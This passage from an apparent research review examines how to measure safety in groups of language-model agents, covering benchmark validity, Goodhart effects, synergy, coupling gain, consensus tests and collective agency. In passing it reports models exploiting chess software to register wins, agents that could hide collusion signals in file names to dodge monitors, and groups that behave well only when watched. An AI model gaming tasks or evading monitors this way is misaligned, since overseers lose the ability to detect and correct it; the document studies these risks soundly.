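A high correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is worthless, because some kinds of safety may really improve as agents become more capable. For example, a more capable agent may delete fewer files by accident. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a metric made of random numbers would have one too.

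*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems when it compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It tested for discriminant validity and for convergent validity, which is whether measures of the same thing agree. When two benchmarks were for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, the correlation between their rankings of the models was frequently close to zero or negative.

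Benchmarks that shared a scoring format also gave more similar results than benchmarks that shared a concept, especially when a language model did the scoring. This is a particular risk in studies of collectives, where one model might score both how well agents coordinate and whether they deceive. The two scores could then rise together because of the judging model's biases.

One bias test in the study describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly, and the models' rankings on this test were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because the concepts they measure have several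 dimensions, so weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad.

Dangerous conduct may have several dimensions too. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored models on 37 behaviours and found that self-preservation was the only one on which models that did better overall tended to do worse. A metric linked to deception therefore needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to predict whether agents will resist shutdown.

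A metric has incremental validity if it improves predictions beyond what people already know. Suppose a coordination score and a deception rate each correlate at 0.6 with general capability and have nothing else in common. They will correlate with each other at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). Someone who already knew how capable the models were would learn nothing about deception from the coordination score, even though that correlation could look promising. For a group metric, the information already available includes the models' capability, the number of agents and the results of testing one agent alone.

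### Why coordination may be neutral as to purpose

Even a valid measure of coordination may give no indication of what the agents are coordinating to do. Suppose that 1% of groups have a harmful aim, that 20% are highly coordinated, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that a group causes harm only if it has both. Out of 10,000 groups:

| | Harmful aim | No harmful aim | Share that cause harm |
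|---|---|---|---|
| High coordination | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
| Low coordination | 80 | 7,920 | 0% |

In the example, a low score rules out harm, and a high score raises the chance of harm from 0.2%, the average for all groups, to 1%. The chance of a harmful aim stays at 1% after a high score, because 20% of groups with a harmful aim score high and so do 20% of the rest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that when people test models by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, a procedure that works equally often on safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about which kind is being tested.

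Such a metric would still let a company skip 8,000 of the 10,000 groups when looking for harm. It could also make another test worth acting on. A test of aims might catch 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Used on all the groups, it would flag 575, 16 of which (2.8%) cause harm. Used only on the highly coordinated groups, it would flag 115, and the same 16 would make up 14% of them. If a pause is worthwhile only above a 5% chance of harm, the two measures together would justify one, though neither would alone.

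The argument fails where one agent can do serious harm alone. Suppose one group in a thousand contains such an agent, regardless of how coordinated the group is. That adds about ten harmful groups to the original 20, and eight of the ten have low scores. The metric would then miss more than a quarter of all harmful groups.

A measure based on agents' messages also fails when the agents share a fault. If 500 coding agents run the same model, each may write the same security hole into a different company's software. No agent has contacted or influenced another, so the measure would be close to zero, yet one attacker could exploit all 500 holes. An agreement metric might detect the pattern, and so might a careful test of a single agent.

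Aim and coordination may not be independent either. If groups with a harmful aim were twice as likely as others to be highly coordinated, a high score would roughly double the chance of a harmful aim, to about 2%. If groups with a harmful aim hid their coordination, some of the most dangerous ones would get low scores. A low score can therefore rule out only harms that require several agents to act together in ways the metric can detect. Experiments and incident records are needed to show how common those harms are compared with others.

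### What happens when agents are optimised against the metric

A metric that has passed all these tests can stop working once people use it to control behaviour. This is Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 about statistical regularities in monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, based on work by Manheim and Garrabrant. All four could affect a company that tried to lower its agents' collusion score.

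In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the design with the best score was probably chosen partly for its luck. If half the variation in a collusion score is random error and a company picks the design with the lowest score, it should expect only about half of the apparent improvement to be real. In the extremal form, the relation no longer holds outside the range in which researchers observed it. Fewer messages might mean less collusion in ordinary groups, but the members of a group with almost no messages might have stopped checking one another.

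In the causal form, which was the mistake behind CAST, changing the measure does not change the outcome because the measure does not cause it. In the adversarial form, the agents manipulate the measure. For example, agents penalised in training for suspicious messages might learn to leave signals in file names instead.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained language models to score well with a reward model, a program that imitates human judgements of quality. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, the reward score kept rising while true performance peaked and then declined. The researchers measured true performance with another, fixed reward model instead of human judges, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about deployed systems. The models they trained were also too weak to manipulate the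 measure deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that more capable ones might.

How badly optimisation damages a metric depends on the kind of errors the metric makes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are rare and the effect is weak. But if very large errors are more common than equally large values of the goal, then among the top scorers, higher scores go with worse results. A collusion metric that is usually slightly wrong would therefore be safer to optimise than one that is usually right but occasionally misses a colluding group completely.

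*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising a metric will stop serving the goal behind it. It cites reasoning models that were told to beat a chess program and often exploited flaws in the software to register a win once they judged that they could not win legally.

These results favour keeping a safety metric out of training and using it only for monitoring. That reduces the pressure on the metric but does not remove it, because developers will still prefer designs that pass. Schultzberg also points out that a company that acts on a score no longer sees what would have happened otherwise. If it never inspects the groups that pass, it cannot discover that dangerous ones have begun to pass. He proposes checking a random sample of the company's score-based decisions by experiment for as long as it relies on the score.

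## What the current group metrics measure

Before researchers can test whether a group metric predicts deception or collusion, they need to know that it measures something about the group. It may not, because agents that run the same model tend to act alike whether or not they influence one another. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code (a separate working copy) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An agreement metric would put this group at 60%, but Anthropic attributes the agreement to the agents' shared model and context rather than to influence between them.

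A group can also score well on a coordination metric while hardly working together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and measured the share of pull requests that were merged into the main version of the code. That share was low for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose edits often conflicted, and much higher for the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. But the typical agent running one of the newer models wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its edits had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while also sharing files with other agents. Anthropic found this by measuring code sharing separately, since the merge rate alone would have suggested that Mythos Preview was good at coordinating.

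Synergy, coupling gain and collective agency are more ambitious measures, and their designers wanted them to capture interaction itself.

### Synergy and the practical criterion

Synergy is information about a group's future that its members provide only when taken together. The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR), a rule that gives 1 when two signals differ and 0 when they match. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and a light comes on in the next round only if the coins differ. Seeing just one coin leaves the odds on the light even, so either coin alone carries 0 bits of information about it. Seeing both coins shows exactly what the light will do, so together they carry 1 bit, the amount needed to settle a fifty-fifty question, and all of it is synergy.

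The opposite of synergy is redundancy. If both agents copy a single coin toss and the light follows it, either agent alone gives the full bit, and looking at the other adds nothing. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies a theory called partial information decomposition to groups of language-model agents. It splits whatever two agents reveal about the future into four parts:

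total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

For the XOR light this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1, and for the copied coin it is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.

A full decomposition for ten agents would need far more data than a short experiment provides. Riedl therefore calculates synergy for pairs of agents and also uses a shortcut for the whole group, which he calls the practical criterion:

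S = I(V_t ; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t ; V_t+1)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. V_t is an overall state of the group in round t, such as its total error, and X_k,t is what agent k does in that round. The formula measures how well the group's current state predicts its next state, then subtracts how well each agent's behaviour, taken alone, predicts that next state. A positive S suggests that the group's state carries information missing from the agents' behaviour taken separately.

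Suppose V records whether two agents' coins differ, and its value stays the same from one round to the next. V then predicts its own next value perfectly and neither coin alone helps predict it, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. S can be negative even when two agents agree completely. If they always make the same choice and stick to it, each agent's choice alone predicts the group's next state, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

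Agents that never interact can still get a positive score. Suppose that each of the two agents tosses a coin once and keeps the result for good, and that V is the number of heads. V carries 1.5 bits about its own future and each agent carries 0.5 bits about V's future, so S = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Riedl compares each positive score with the scores of shuffled data rather than taking it at face value.

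### What synergy showed in a guessing game

In Riedl's main experiment, ten agents running GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50. Their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all reason alike get stuck in this game. If the target is 95 and everyone guesses 9, the total of 90 is too low. If everyone then guesses 10, the total of 100 is too high. The group can succeed only if some agents guess lower than others, so the game is nearly ideal for looking for synergy.

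Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

Riedl shuffled the data in two ways to find out where any synergy came from. The first swaps guesses among agents within a round. This keeps the round's total the same but separates each agent from its habits, so a score that depends on stable roles should fall. The second shuffles rounds in time. The main text describes this as preserving each agent's own pattern while breaking the alignment between agents, but the appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together, which would also scramble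 the individual patterns.

If the appendix is right, agents that merely persist in their own habits, like the pair that each tossed one coin, might also score higher than the shuffled data. Riedl partly guards against this by removing each agent's trend over time and, in another check, by subtracting the behaviour of simple programs that follow binary search. The typical score stayed above zero in both cases.

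The evidence for synergy is strong only when Riedl pools the groups. Combining the results of all 600 groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. When the groups were tested individually, about 3.5% had a practical criterion significantly higher than the shuffled data at the 5% level, which is fewer than chance would produce. On the pairwise measure, about 32% of groups were individually significant. Pooling is a legitimate way to show that GPT-4.1 groups in general have some synergy, but someone monitoring a deployed system wants to know about one particular group.

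It is also unclear which prompt produced the most synergy. On the pairwise measure, 37% of the plain groups and 44% of the persona groups showed significant synergy, but only 18% of the groups told to think about the other agents did. Yet these last groups were the only ones in which sets of three agents reliably carried information about the group's future. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair provided almost no extra information, so the prompt seems to have aligned the agents around a common signal. Riedl describes this state as stable but "informationally redundant".

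The result also depends on the statistical method. Riedl's main analysis sorts guesses into two bins, high and low. With three bins and a correction for time trends, the plain and persona groups showed pairwise synergy, but the groups told to think about others did not (p = 0.991). With three bins and the mechanical programs as the baseline, only the groups told to think about others showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably prefers the second result because its baseline is stricter, but the ranking of the three conditions reverses with the choice of baseline, so the metric is not ready for more important comparisons.

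The scores were weakly related to success. The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Riedl calculated these scores from only the first ten rounds because groups that succeed early have less time to develop synergy, which could make synergy look harmful.

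He also tested whether the instruction to think about others improved success by raising synergy (causal mediation). The estimated effect was 3.4 percentage points (p = 0.053). He calls this result marginal in the main text and significant in the appendix.

Another difficulty is that the prompt included instructions to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", which is part of what Riedl then measured. Agents that complemented one another may simply have been following these instructions. That is still a kind of interaction, but it is weak evidence that complementary roles emerge without such instructions.

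Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, found the target in only 5.5% to 14% of runs and mostly swung between too high and too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups succeeded in 60% to 75% of runs. The pooled practical criterion for the Gemini groups was not significant, but the bias-corrected version was significant with two of the three prompts. Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to work out what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were reconsidering.

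So synergy appears to reflect how agents fit together, at least on average and in a game designed to bring it out. Riedl presents it as a structural property that simple systems can also have, and warns against treating it as evidence of sophisticated thought. The experiments did not measure deception, collusion or power-seeking.

### Coupling gain

Coupling gain is easier to interpret. It is how far an agent moves its stated opinion for each unit of change in a neighbour's. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures it by asking an agent for its opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, showing it a neighbour's opinion, and asking again. Yang repeats this with neighbours at many points on the scale and fits a straight line through the results:

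updated opinion = constant + γ × neighbour's opinion

The slope γ is the coupling gain. It is 0 for an agent that ignores its neighbour and 1 for an agent that adopts the neighbour's view completely.

Across five recent models, coupling gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a neighbour's opinion moves from 20 to 80, the Claude agent's answer shifts by 9 points and the DeepSeek agent's by about 26. The confidence intervals are less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Unlike the practical criterion, coupling gain clearly distinguishes between models.

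But the gain may not measure social influence. Yang replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number and found almost the same effect. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with the number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09 respectively. Yang concludes that the gain measures how strongly a model responds to evidence of any kind. This may not matter much for safety, since an agent that follows numbers can still be manipulated. Still, a high gain is not a sign of loyalty or deference to other agents.

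None of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour. When Yang started two communities at opposite ends of the scale, the gap between them shrank to about half its original size or less, unless the prompt gave the agents a confirmation bias. Polarisation in a simulation like this therefore reflects the agents' instructions.

### Telling genuine consensus from a shared belief

Yang also offers a test of whether a group's consensus came from its discussion. The experimenter runs the same group several times with different starting opinions, then compares the average opinion at the end with the average at the start. If the agents are really averaging one another's views, a group that starts at 30 should finish near 30, and one that starts at 70 should finish near 70. If the model already has a firm view, every group will finish in the same place. In symbols:

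m_final = (1 − κ) × m_start + κ × p

Here m is the group's average opinion, p is the opinion the model gives when asked alone, and κ is how far that prior opinion overrides the group. A line fitted to the final average opinion against the starting one has a slope of 1 − κ. The bias is the average shift from start to finish, κ × (p − m_start). Genuine averaging gives a slope near 1 and a bias near 0. A slope near 0 means the model's prior opinion decided the outcome.

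Yang ran this test with four models and six claims. On debatable topics, such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of all four models averaged, with a bias of at most 1.5 points. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude groups shifted by −46.2 points. The formula predicts about −46, because the groups started at an average of 48 and Claude rates the claim at about 2 when asked alone. GPT-5.5 groups shifted almost as far and DeepSeek groups shifted by −18.4, but Gemini 3.5 Flash groups shifted by only −0.2.

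The groups could not go below 0 on the scale, which might have distorted these results, so Yang added facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (about 71). Groups of Qwen3.7 Max ended up at the right answer whether they started at 15 or 90.

The cut-off between the two categories involves some judgement. DeepSeek groups shifted by −6.5 points on the claim that vaccines are harmful, and Yang counts this as averaging even though the confidence interval excludes zero.

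Yang uses these results to correct a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, which attributed consensus among agents to an inherent bias towards accuracy. According to Yang, that conclusion conflates real averaging on debatable topics with prior beliefs on settled facts, and the balance between the two depends on the model.

A group can pass the test for "genuine" consensus while agreeing on something false. A Gemini group that starts out fairly sure that the Earth is flat will remain so, and passes. The Claude group fails because its agents already know that the Earth isn't flat. Someone worried about false beliefs spreading through a collective would usually prefer the group that fails. The test helps determine what a consensus rate measures, but not whether the consensus is safe.

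### From one neighbour to a group

Coupling gain would mainly be useful for predicting what groups do, but in its simplest form it fails to do this. Yang first measured how far a single agent moves when it faces a whole group whose written arguments lean away from its own view. Yang then put six agents running the same model, with divided opinions, in a free-text discussion, and repeated this five times for each of five models.

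| Model | One-to-one coupling gain | Pull of a free-text group | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

One-to-one coupling ranked these societies in the wrong order, since the three models that yielded most to a single neighbour stayed divided while the two that yielded least reached near-agreement. The pull of a group correctly separated the societies that stayed divided from those that nearly agreed. The same split appeared when Yang used ten agents, started them unevenly, or let them hear only their nearest neighbours, although GPT-5.5 and Claude groups converged less when each agent had just two neighbours.

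Predicting five models correctly is not strong evidence, because a random guess about which two would converge has a one in ten chance of being right. Yang therefore added eleven models with publicly available weights. Across all sixteen, models with a stronger group pull tended to have a smaller final spread (r = −0.70, p = 0.008), and group pull accounts for about half of the variation in final spread. Mixtral 8x22B is a clear exception, since its agents had a high group pull but stayed divided.

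Standard models of opinion change cannot explain why an agent would follow one neighbour but ignore five. In those models, an agent adds up or averages its neighbours' opinions, so a united group must influence it at least as much as one of its members would. Yang proves this and takes the results as a sign that the agents combine opinions in some other way. But the evidence that agents more influenced by a single neighbour are less influenced by a group comes from fifteen AI models and is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

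Part of the reversal may come from the switch from numbers to words. When a single neighbour gives a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rises from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's falls from 0.43 to 0.27, which already puts these two in the right order. When opinions are stated as numbers, a group pulls harder than a single neighbour, consistent with the standard models. Claude's gain, for example, rises from 0.15 with one neighbour to 0.42 with a group. Separating the effect of words from that of the number of neighbours would require written one-to-one gains for all sixteen models.

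The successful prediction also involves a predictor and an outcome that are fairly similar, since an agent that moves towards a group in one exchange will tend to converge with it over four rounds. Still, Yang measured the predictor by testing agents individually against a group, so it is a kind of single-agent baseline, and a better one than the gain from a single neighbour. Other work on predicting group behaviour from individual responses uses a related quantity, the force that a majority exerts on an agent.

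Yang's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its societies had only six to ten agents. Yang has released the code and the logs of each run, so others can check the results. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* also has one author but appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

### Data leakage and experimental design

Some researchers doubt that much of the reported emergence comes from interaction. Yang cites two such critiques from 2025. One is Barrie and Törnberg's *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The other, *The PIMMUR Principles* by Zhou and colleagues, examines the validity of experiments on societies of language models, and Yang describes its approach as a qualitative checklist.

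Data leakage means that the answer to a test was already in the model's training data. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about games and social experiments. A model that recognises an experiment could reproduce the well-known result from its training data, and the logs might look the same as if the agents had reached it together. This would be a serious problem for group metrics, which are calculated from those logs.

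The worry applies only partly to Riedl's guessing game. In 2024, before the release of GPT-4.1, Goldstone and colleagues published results for human groups playing the game, and Riedl's plain prompt resembles the instructions for human players. The model's training data might therefore have included the finding that successful groups divide into different roles. But ten copies of the same model would all have been trained on that finding, and it would not help any one of them determine whether its role was to guess high or low. The agents would still need the game's feedback to sort them into roles.

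Poor experimental design can also produce apparent emergence, even when the model has never seen the experiment. One example is the instruction to complement the group. Another is the experiment by Savcisens and colleagues, in which 48 identical agents agreed before they had communicated. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a 2025 position paper, makes the broader argument that many systems that developers call multi-agent lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. A group metric applied to such a system has little interaction to measure.

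Yang offers the slope-and-bias test as a quantitative answer to these critiques, and it answers part of them. If a model has memorised a particular conclusion, its groups will reach it from any starting point, and the slope will be close to 0. But a model could also have memorised a process. For example, it might have learned from its training data that people in discussions tend to meet in the middle. Its agents would then average their opinions, the slope would be close to 1, and the test would classify the result as genuine.

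This second possibility may be less damaging than it sounds. People also learn from others how to behave in groups, and we still count their compromises as real. For predicting what a deployed system will do, the origin of a habit matters less than whether it persists outside the laboratory. Leakage is a concern mainly because a habit tied to one famous experiment may disappear when the task looks different.

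Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, provide evidence that interaction can have effects of its own, although they were studying group size rather than leakage. They found that interaction can strengthen individual agents' biases, create new ones, or overturn what the agents prefer individually, and that these effects change with group size in unexpected ways. Agents that simply remembered how an experiment ends would not obviously produce this pattern. "Bias" here means a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on in a deliberately minimal task, as a summary from City St George's, the London university, notes. It does not mean a departure from human values.

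### When a group counts as one agent

Synergy and coupling gain describe how agents affect one another, but not what the group is trying to achieve. As the earlier example showed, a coordination score may not distinguish groups with harmful aims from other groups. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) comes closest to measuring a group's goal. It proposes that a group counts as one agent when treating it as a single rational actor with a goal successfully predicts what it does. This definition does not require the members to share beliefs or intentions.

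Their example is actor-critic, a common design in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only objective is accuracy. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A earns a reward 30% of the time and action B 70% of the time. The critic learns these rates, and the actor picks B. If A later starts to earn a reward 90% of the time, the critic updates its predictions and the actor switches to A. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but anyone who assumed the pair was a single agent seeking reward would have predicted both choices.

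To make this precise, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed causal model, in which every member appears separately, with a simple one in which the group is a single decision-maker. The simple model is valid if it gives the right answer under every relevant intervention:

P_detailed(τ(V) ; y) = P_simple(V* ; ω(y))

Here y is a change to the members' circumstances, such as a new payoff, and ω translates it into a change for the group. V is everything that happens in the detailed model, and τ translates that into the simple model, whose variables are V*. The two sides must match for every permitted change. The group is then an agent with utility function U if its decision in the simple model maximises the expected value of U in all circumstances.

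This definition requires interventions. A pair that always picks B when B gives the highest reward might be pursuing the reward, or it might just have a habit of picking B. We can only tell which by changing the rewards.

Whether two agents with the same goal count as one agent can depend on how they reason about each other. For example, two agents might both receive 2 points if they both go right, 1 point if they both go left, and nothing otherwise. If each takes the other's choice as given, they can get stuck going left, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both would always go right, so modelling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction here. The pair does count as one agent if each member expects the other to adapt to its choice.

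Anything maximises a utility function that values every outcome equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues also define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must change in at least some circumstances. They prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' strategies never respond to changes elsewhere in the system and a technical condition holds. Such a guarantee would be valuable for AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two systems argue opposite sides, because the method fails if they secretly pursue a common aim. But agents built on language models respond to almost everything they read, so this proof would rarely apply to them.

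This method improves on other group metrics because its result includes a goal. Two swarms with the same coordination score but different aims would need different utility functions to predict their behaviour. But many utility functions can fit the same behaviour. A group that behaves well whenever someone is watching will appear to have a harmless goal until an experimenter tests it in circumstances where a harmful goal would lead to different behaviour.

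Jørgensen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted the outcome with a model that treats each country as a single agent. When the countries chose the median vote, the model's error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. Under a voting scheme that uses payments to make citizens report their preferences honestly, the error was 95.0% lower, but this scheme mathematically guarantees that each country acts as one agent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's.

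These results fit the intuition that only some ways of making decisions turn a crowd into something like an agent. They also show that collective agency can be a matter of degree. But the simulation contained no language models, and the paper only suggests applications to groups of them.

The main objection is practical. In its list of research it would like to fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation cites this paper and an earlier proposal by Szabo and Teo as examples of work that either needs "infeasibly many observations and interventions" or relies on abstractions that are hard to apply to real systems. It does not specify which problem applies to which proposal. Hammond works at the foundation, so the criticism is not hostile.

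Both problems seem to apply to some extent. The voting model needed 1,000 sampled interventions to train and another 500 to test, which took a few minutes on a laptop. If each intervention required a 12-hour run like those of Anthropic's game-building swarms, all 1,500 would take 18,000 hours, or about two years if run one after another. Jørgensen and colleagues also knew what form the citizens' preferences took and could give the countries' preferences the same form. Nobody has a comparable formula for the preferences a swarm of coding agents might have, or a list of the circumstances in which a dangerous goal would become apparent.

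## Experiments that predict group outcomes from individual responses

Running a swarm of coding agents 1,500 times could take years, but asking a single agent 1,500 short questions is quick and cheap. Several researchers have therefore tried to predict what a group will do from the way one agent responds to the choices of others. They follow roughly the same steps:

1. Describe a social situation to an agent, such as "30 of your 50 friends support A", and ask it to choose. Repeat the question many times and vary the numbers.
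2. Turn the answers into a response function, which gives the probability that an agent makes a choice, given what it has seen other agents do.
3. Put that function into a model of the group. This can be a simulation in which a random draw replaces each call to the language model, or a mean-field forecast, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with an average.
4. Run a full population of language-model agents and compare the result with the prediction.

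Suppose an agent chooses A 70% of the time when 60% of the others support it, and 85% of the time when 70% of them do. Under a mean-field forecast, a large group that starts at 60% support for A would move to about 70%, then 85%, and on towards consensus.

Such forecasts are single-agent baselines because researchers can make them without observing a group. Unlike in ordinary tests of one model, the researchers show the agent what others have chosen.

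### Majority force and the size at which consensus fails

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied almost the simplest decision possible in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; peer-reviewed version in *Science Advances*, 2026). Each agent saw a list of randomly named "friends" and the option each one supported, then replied with the option it wanted to support. The options were the letters k and z rather than words like "yes" and "no", because models tend to prefer "yes" whatever the others say. The agents had no memory, and the prompt gave them no reason to agree.

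Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. If 35 agents out of 50 support k, m is 0.4. An agent with a majority force of 0 would choose k half the time, one with a force of 1 would choose it 69% of the time, and one with a force of 3 would choose it 92% of the time.

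The experiment covered ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, all now old. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit the curve and leaned slightly against small majorities, although De Marzo told ScienceAlert that all ten models follow the same law.

Physicists use the same formula for magnets, so its consequences are well known. A large group settles where

m = tanh(βm)

If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0 and the group stays evenly split. If β is 1.5, the group settles at an m of about 0.86, which means that 93% of agents choose one option and 7% choose the other.

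Even in a group that agrees completely, each agent has a probability of about e^(−2β) of switching when asked again. A group of N agents will therefore tend to have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number is below one only when

β > ½ ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. It rises as groups grow, whereas the majority force of most models falls. The size at which the two meet is the largest group that can readily reach consensus.

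| Model | Size at which consensus breaks down | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | more than 3.5 |

Beyond this size, consensus remains possible, but the expected wait grows exponentially. As predicted, the time to reach consensus in full populations rose sharply as Llama and GPT-4o groups approached their limits, while GPT-4 Turbo groups still agreed quickly at 1,000 agents. The GPT-4 Turbo result comes from a single run. In another simulation, 150 Llama agents that failed to agree split by opinion, and the resulting groups kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together.

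Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, could reach consensus in larger groups. If majority force correlated with deception, general capability might explain both.

The experiment also left out most of what makes real cooperation difficult. As ScienceAlert points out, there was no right answer, no reward and no unequal information, and the agents did not have to divide up any work. De Marzo says the result shows that a basic ingredient is present, not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

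### Groups that get stuck on a choice their members disfavour

Models have no strong feelings about k and z, but they do lean one way on many political questions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They added a bias, h, to the formula:

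P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The bias has the same effect as extra group support for one option. If h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group behaves like an unbiased agent in a group where 60% support the first option.

A large enough real majority can outweigh the bias. For example, when agents with a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.2 are evenly split, each chooses the first option 69% of the time, so the group moves towards it. But if 95% of them start out supporting the second option, each has only a 6% chance of choosing the first, and the group settles with about 94% still supporting the option its members disfavour. With a bias of 0.4, the same group would move to the first option. At this majority force, that happens once the bias exceeds about 0.27.

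Both outcomes occurred in groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Groups that started evenly split between "biological sex classification" and "gender self-identification" moved towards the latter. When 45 of the 50 agents started out favouring biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed with it. On energy, the groups ended up supporting renewables whatever their starting split.

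De Marzo and colleagues then tested the theory on 20 random pairs of opinions for each model. They ran ten groups per pair, each starting with about 95% of its members holding the disfavoured opinion. They report that the predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which groups recovered. More than 60% of all the pairs fell on the side where a group can get stuck for Gemma, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

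The paper concludes that aligning individual agents "provides no guarantee of collective safety". This is true if the only individual test is to ask each agent for its opinion in isolation. But the theory used how individual agents respond to majorities to predict which groups would get stuck, so an individual test that measured those responses could have revealed the risk. The paper also uses "misalignment" to mean only that a group holds the position opposite to the one it would normally choose. If a model's leaning were harmful, a group could become "misaligned" by settling on something better.

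### How collective bias depends on group size

In both of those experiments, each agent saw the whole group. Flint et al. studied agents that meet one partner at a time. Each agent picks one of two words, and both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters.

With two words and five encounters, there are only 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. Flint et al. tabulated a model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, which let them simulate populations far too large to run with a real language model. They report that the simulations agree closely with direct runs.

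GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet "African" won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and all groups of 1,000. Early chance can decide which word wins in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where slight tendencies in how agents respond to their memories decide the result.

Interaction can reverse a preference. Agents running Llama 3.1 individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test on five agents would have missed the reversal. No single group size would be large enough for every test. Llama groups choosing between "short" and "tall" had a fully predictable winner with two agents, while Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed around 10,000.

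The mean-field theory also explains some failures to agree. Large Llama populations often could not settle on "less" or "more". In the theory's equations, agreement on either word is unstable, so the population drifts away from it.

Larger groups were therefore more predictable in this experiment, whereas the agents choosing between k and z had more trouble reaching consensus as their groups grew. Evidently, results about group size from agents that see everyone don't apply to agents that see one partner at a time.

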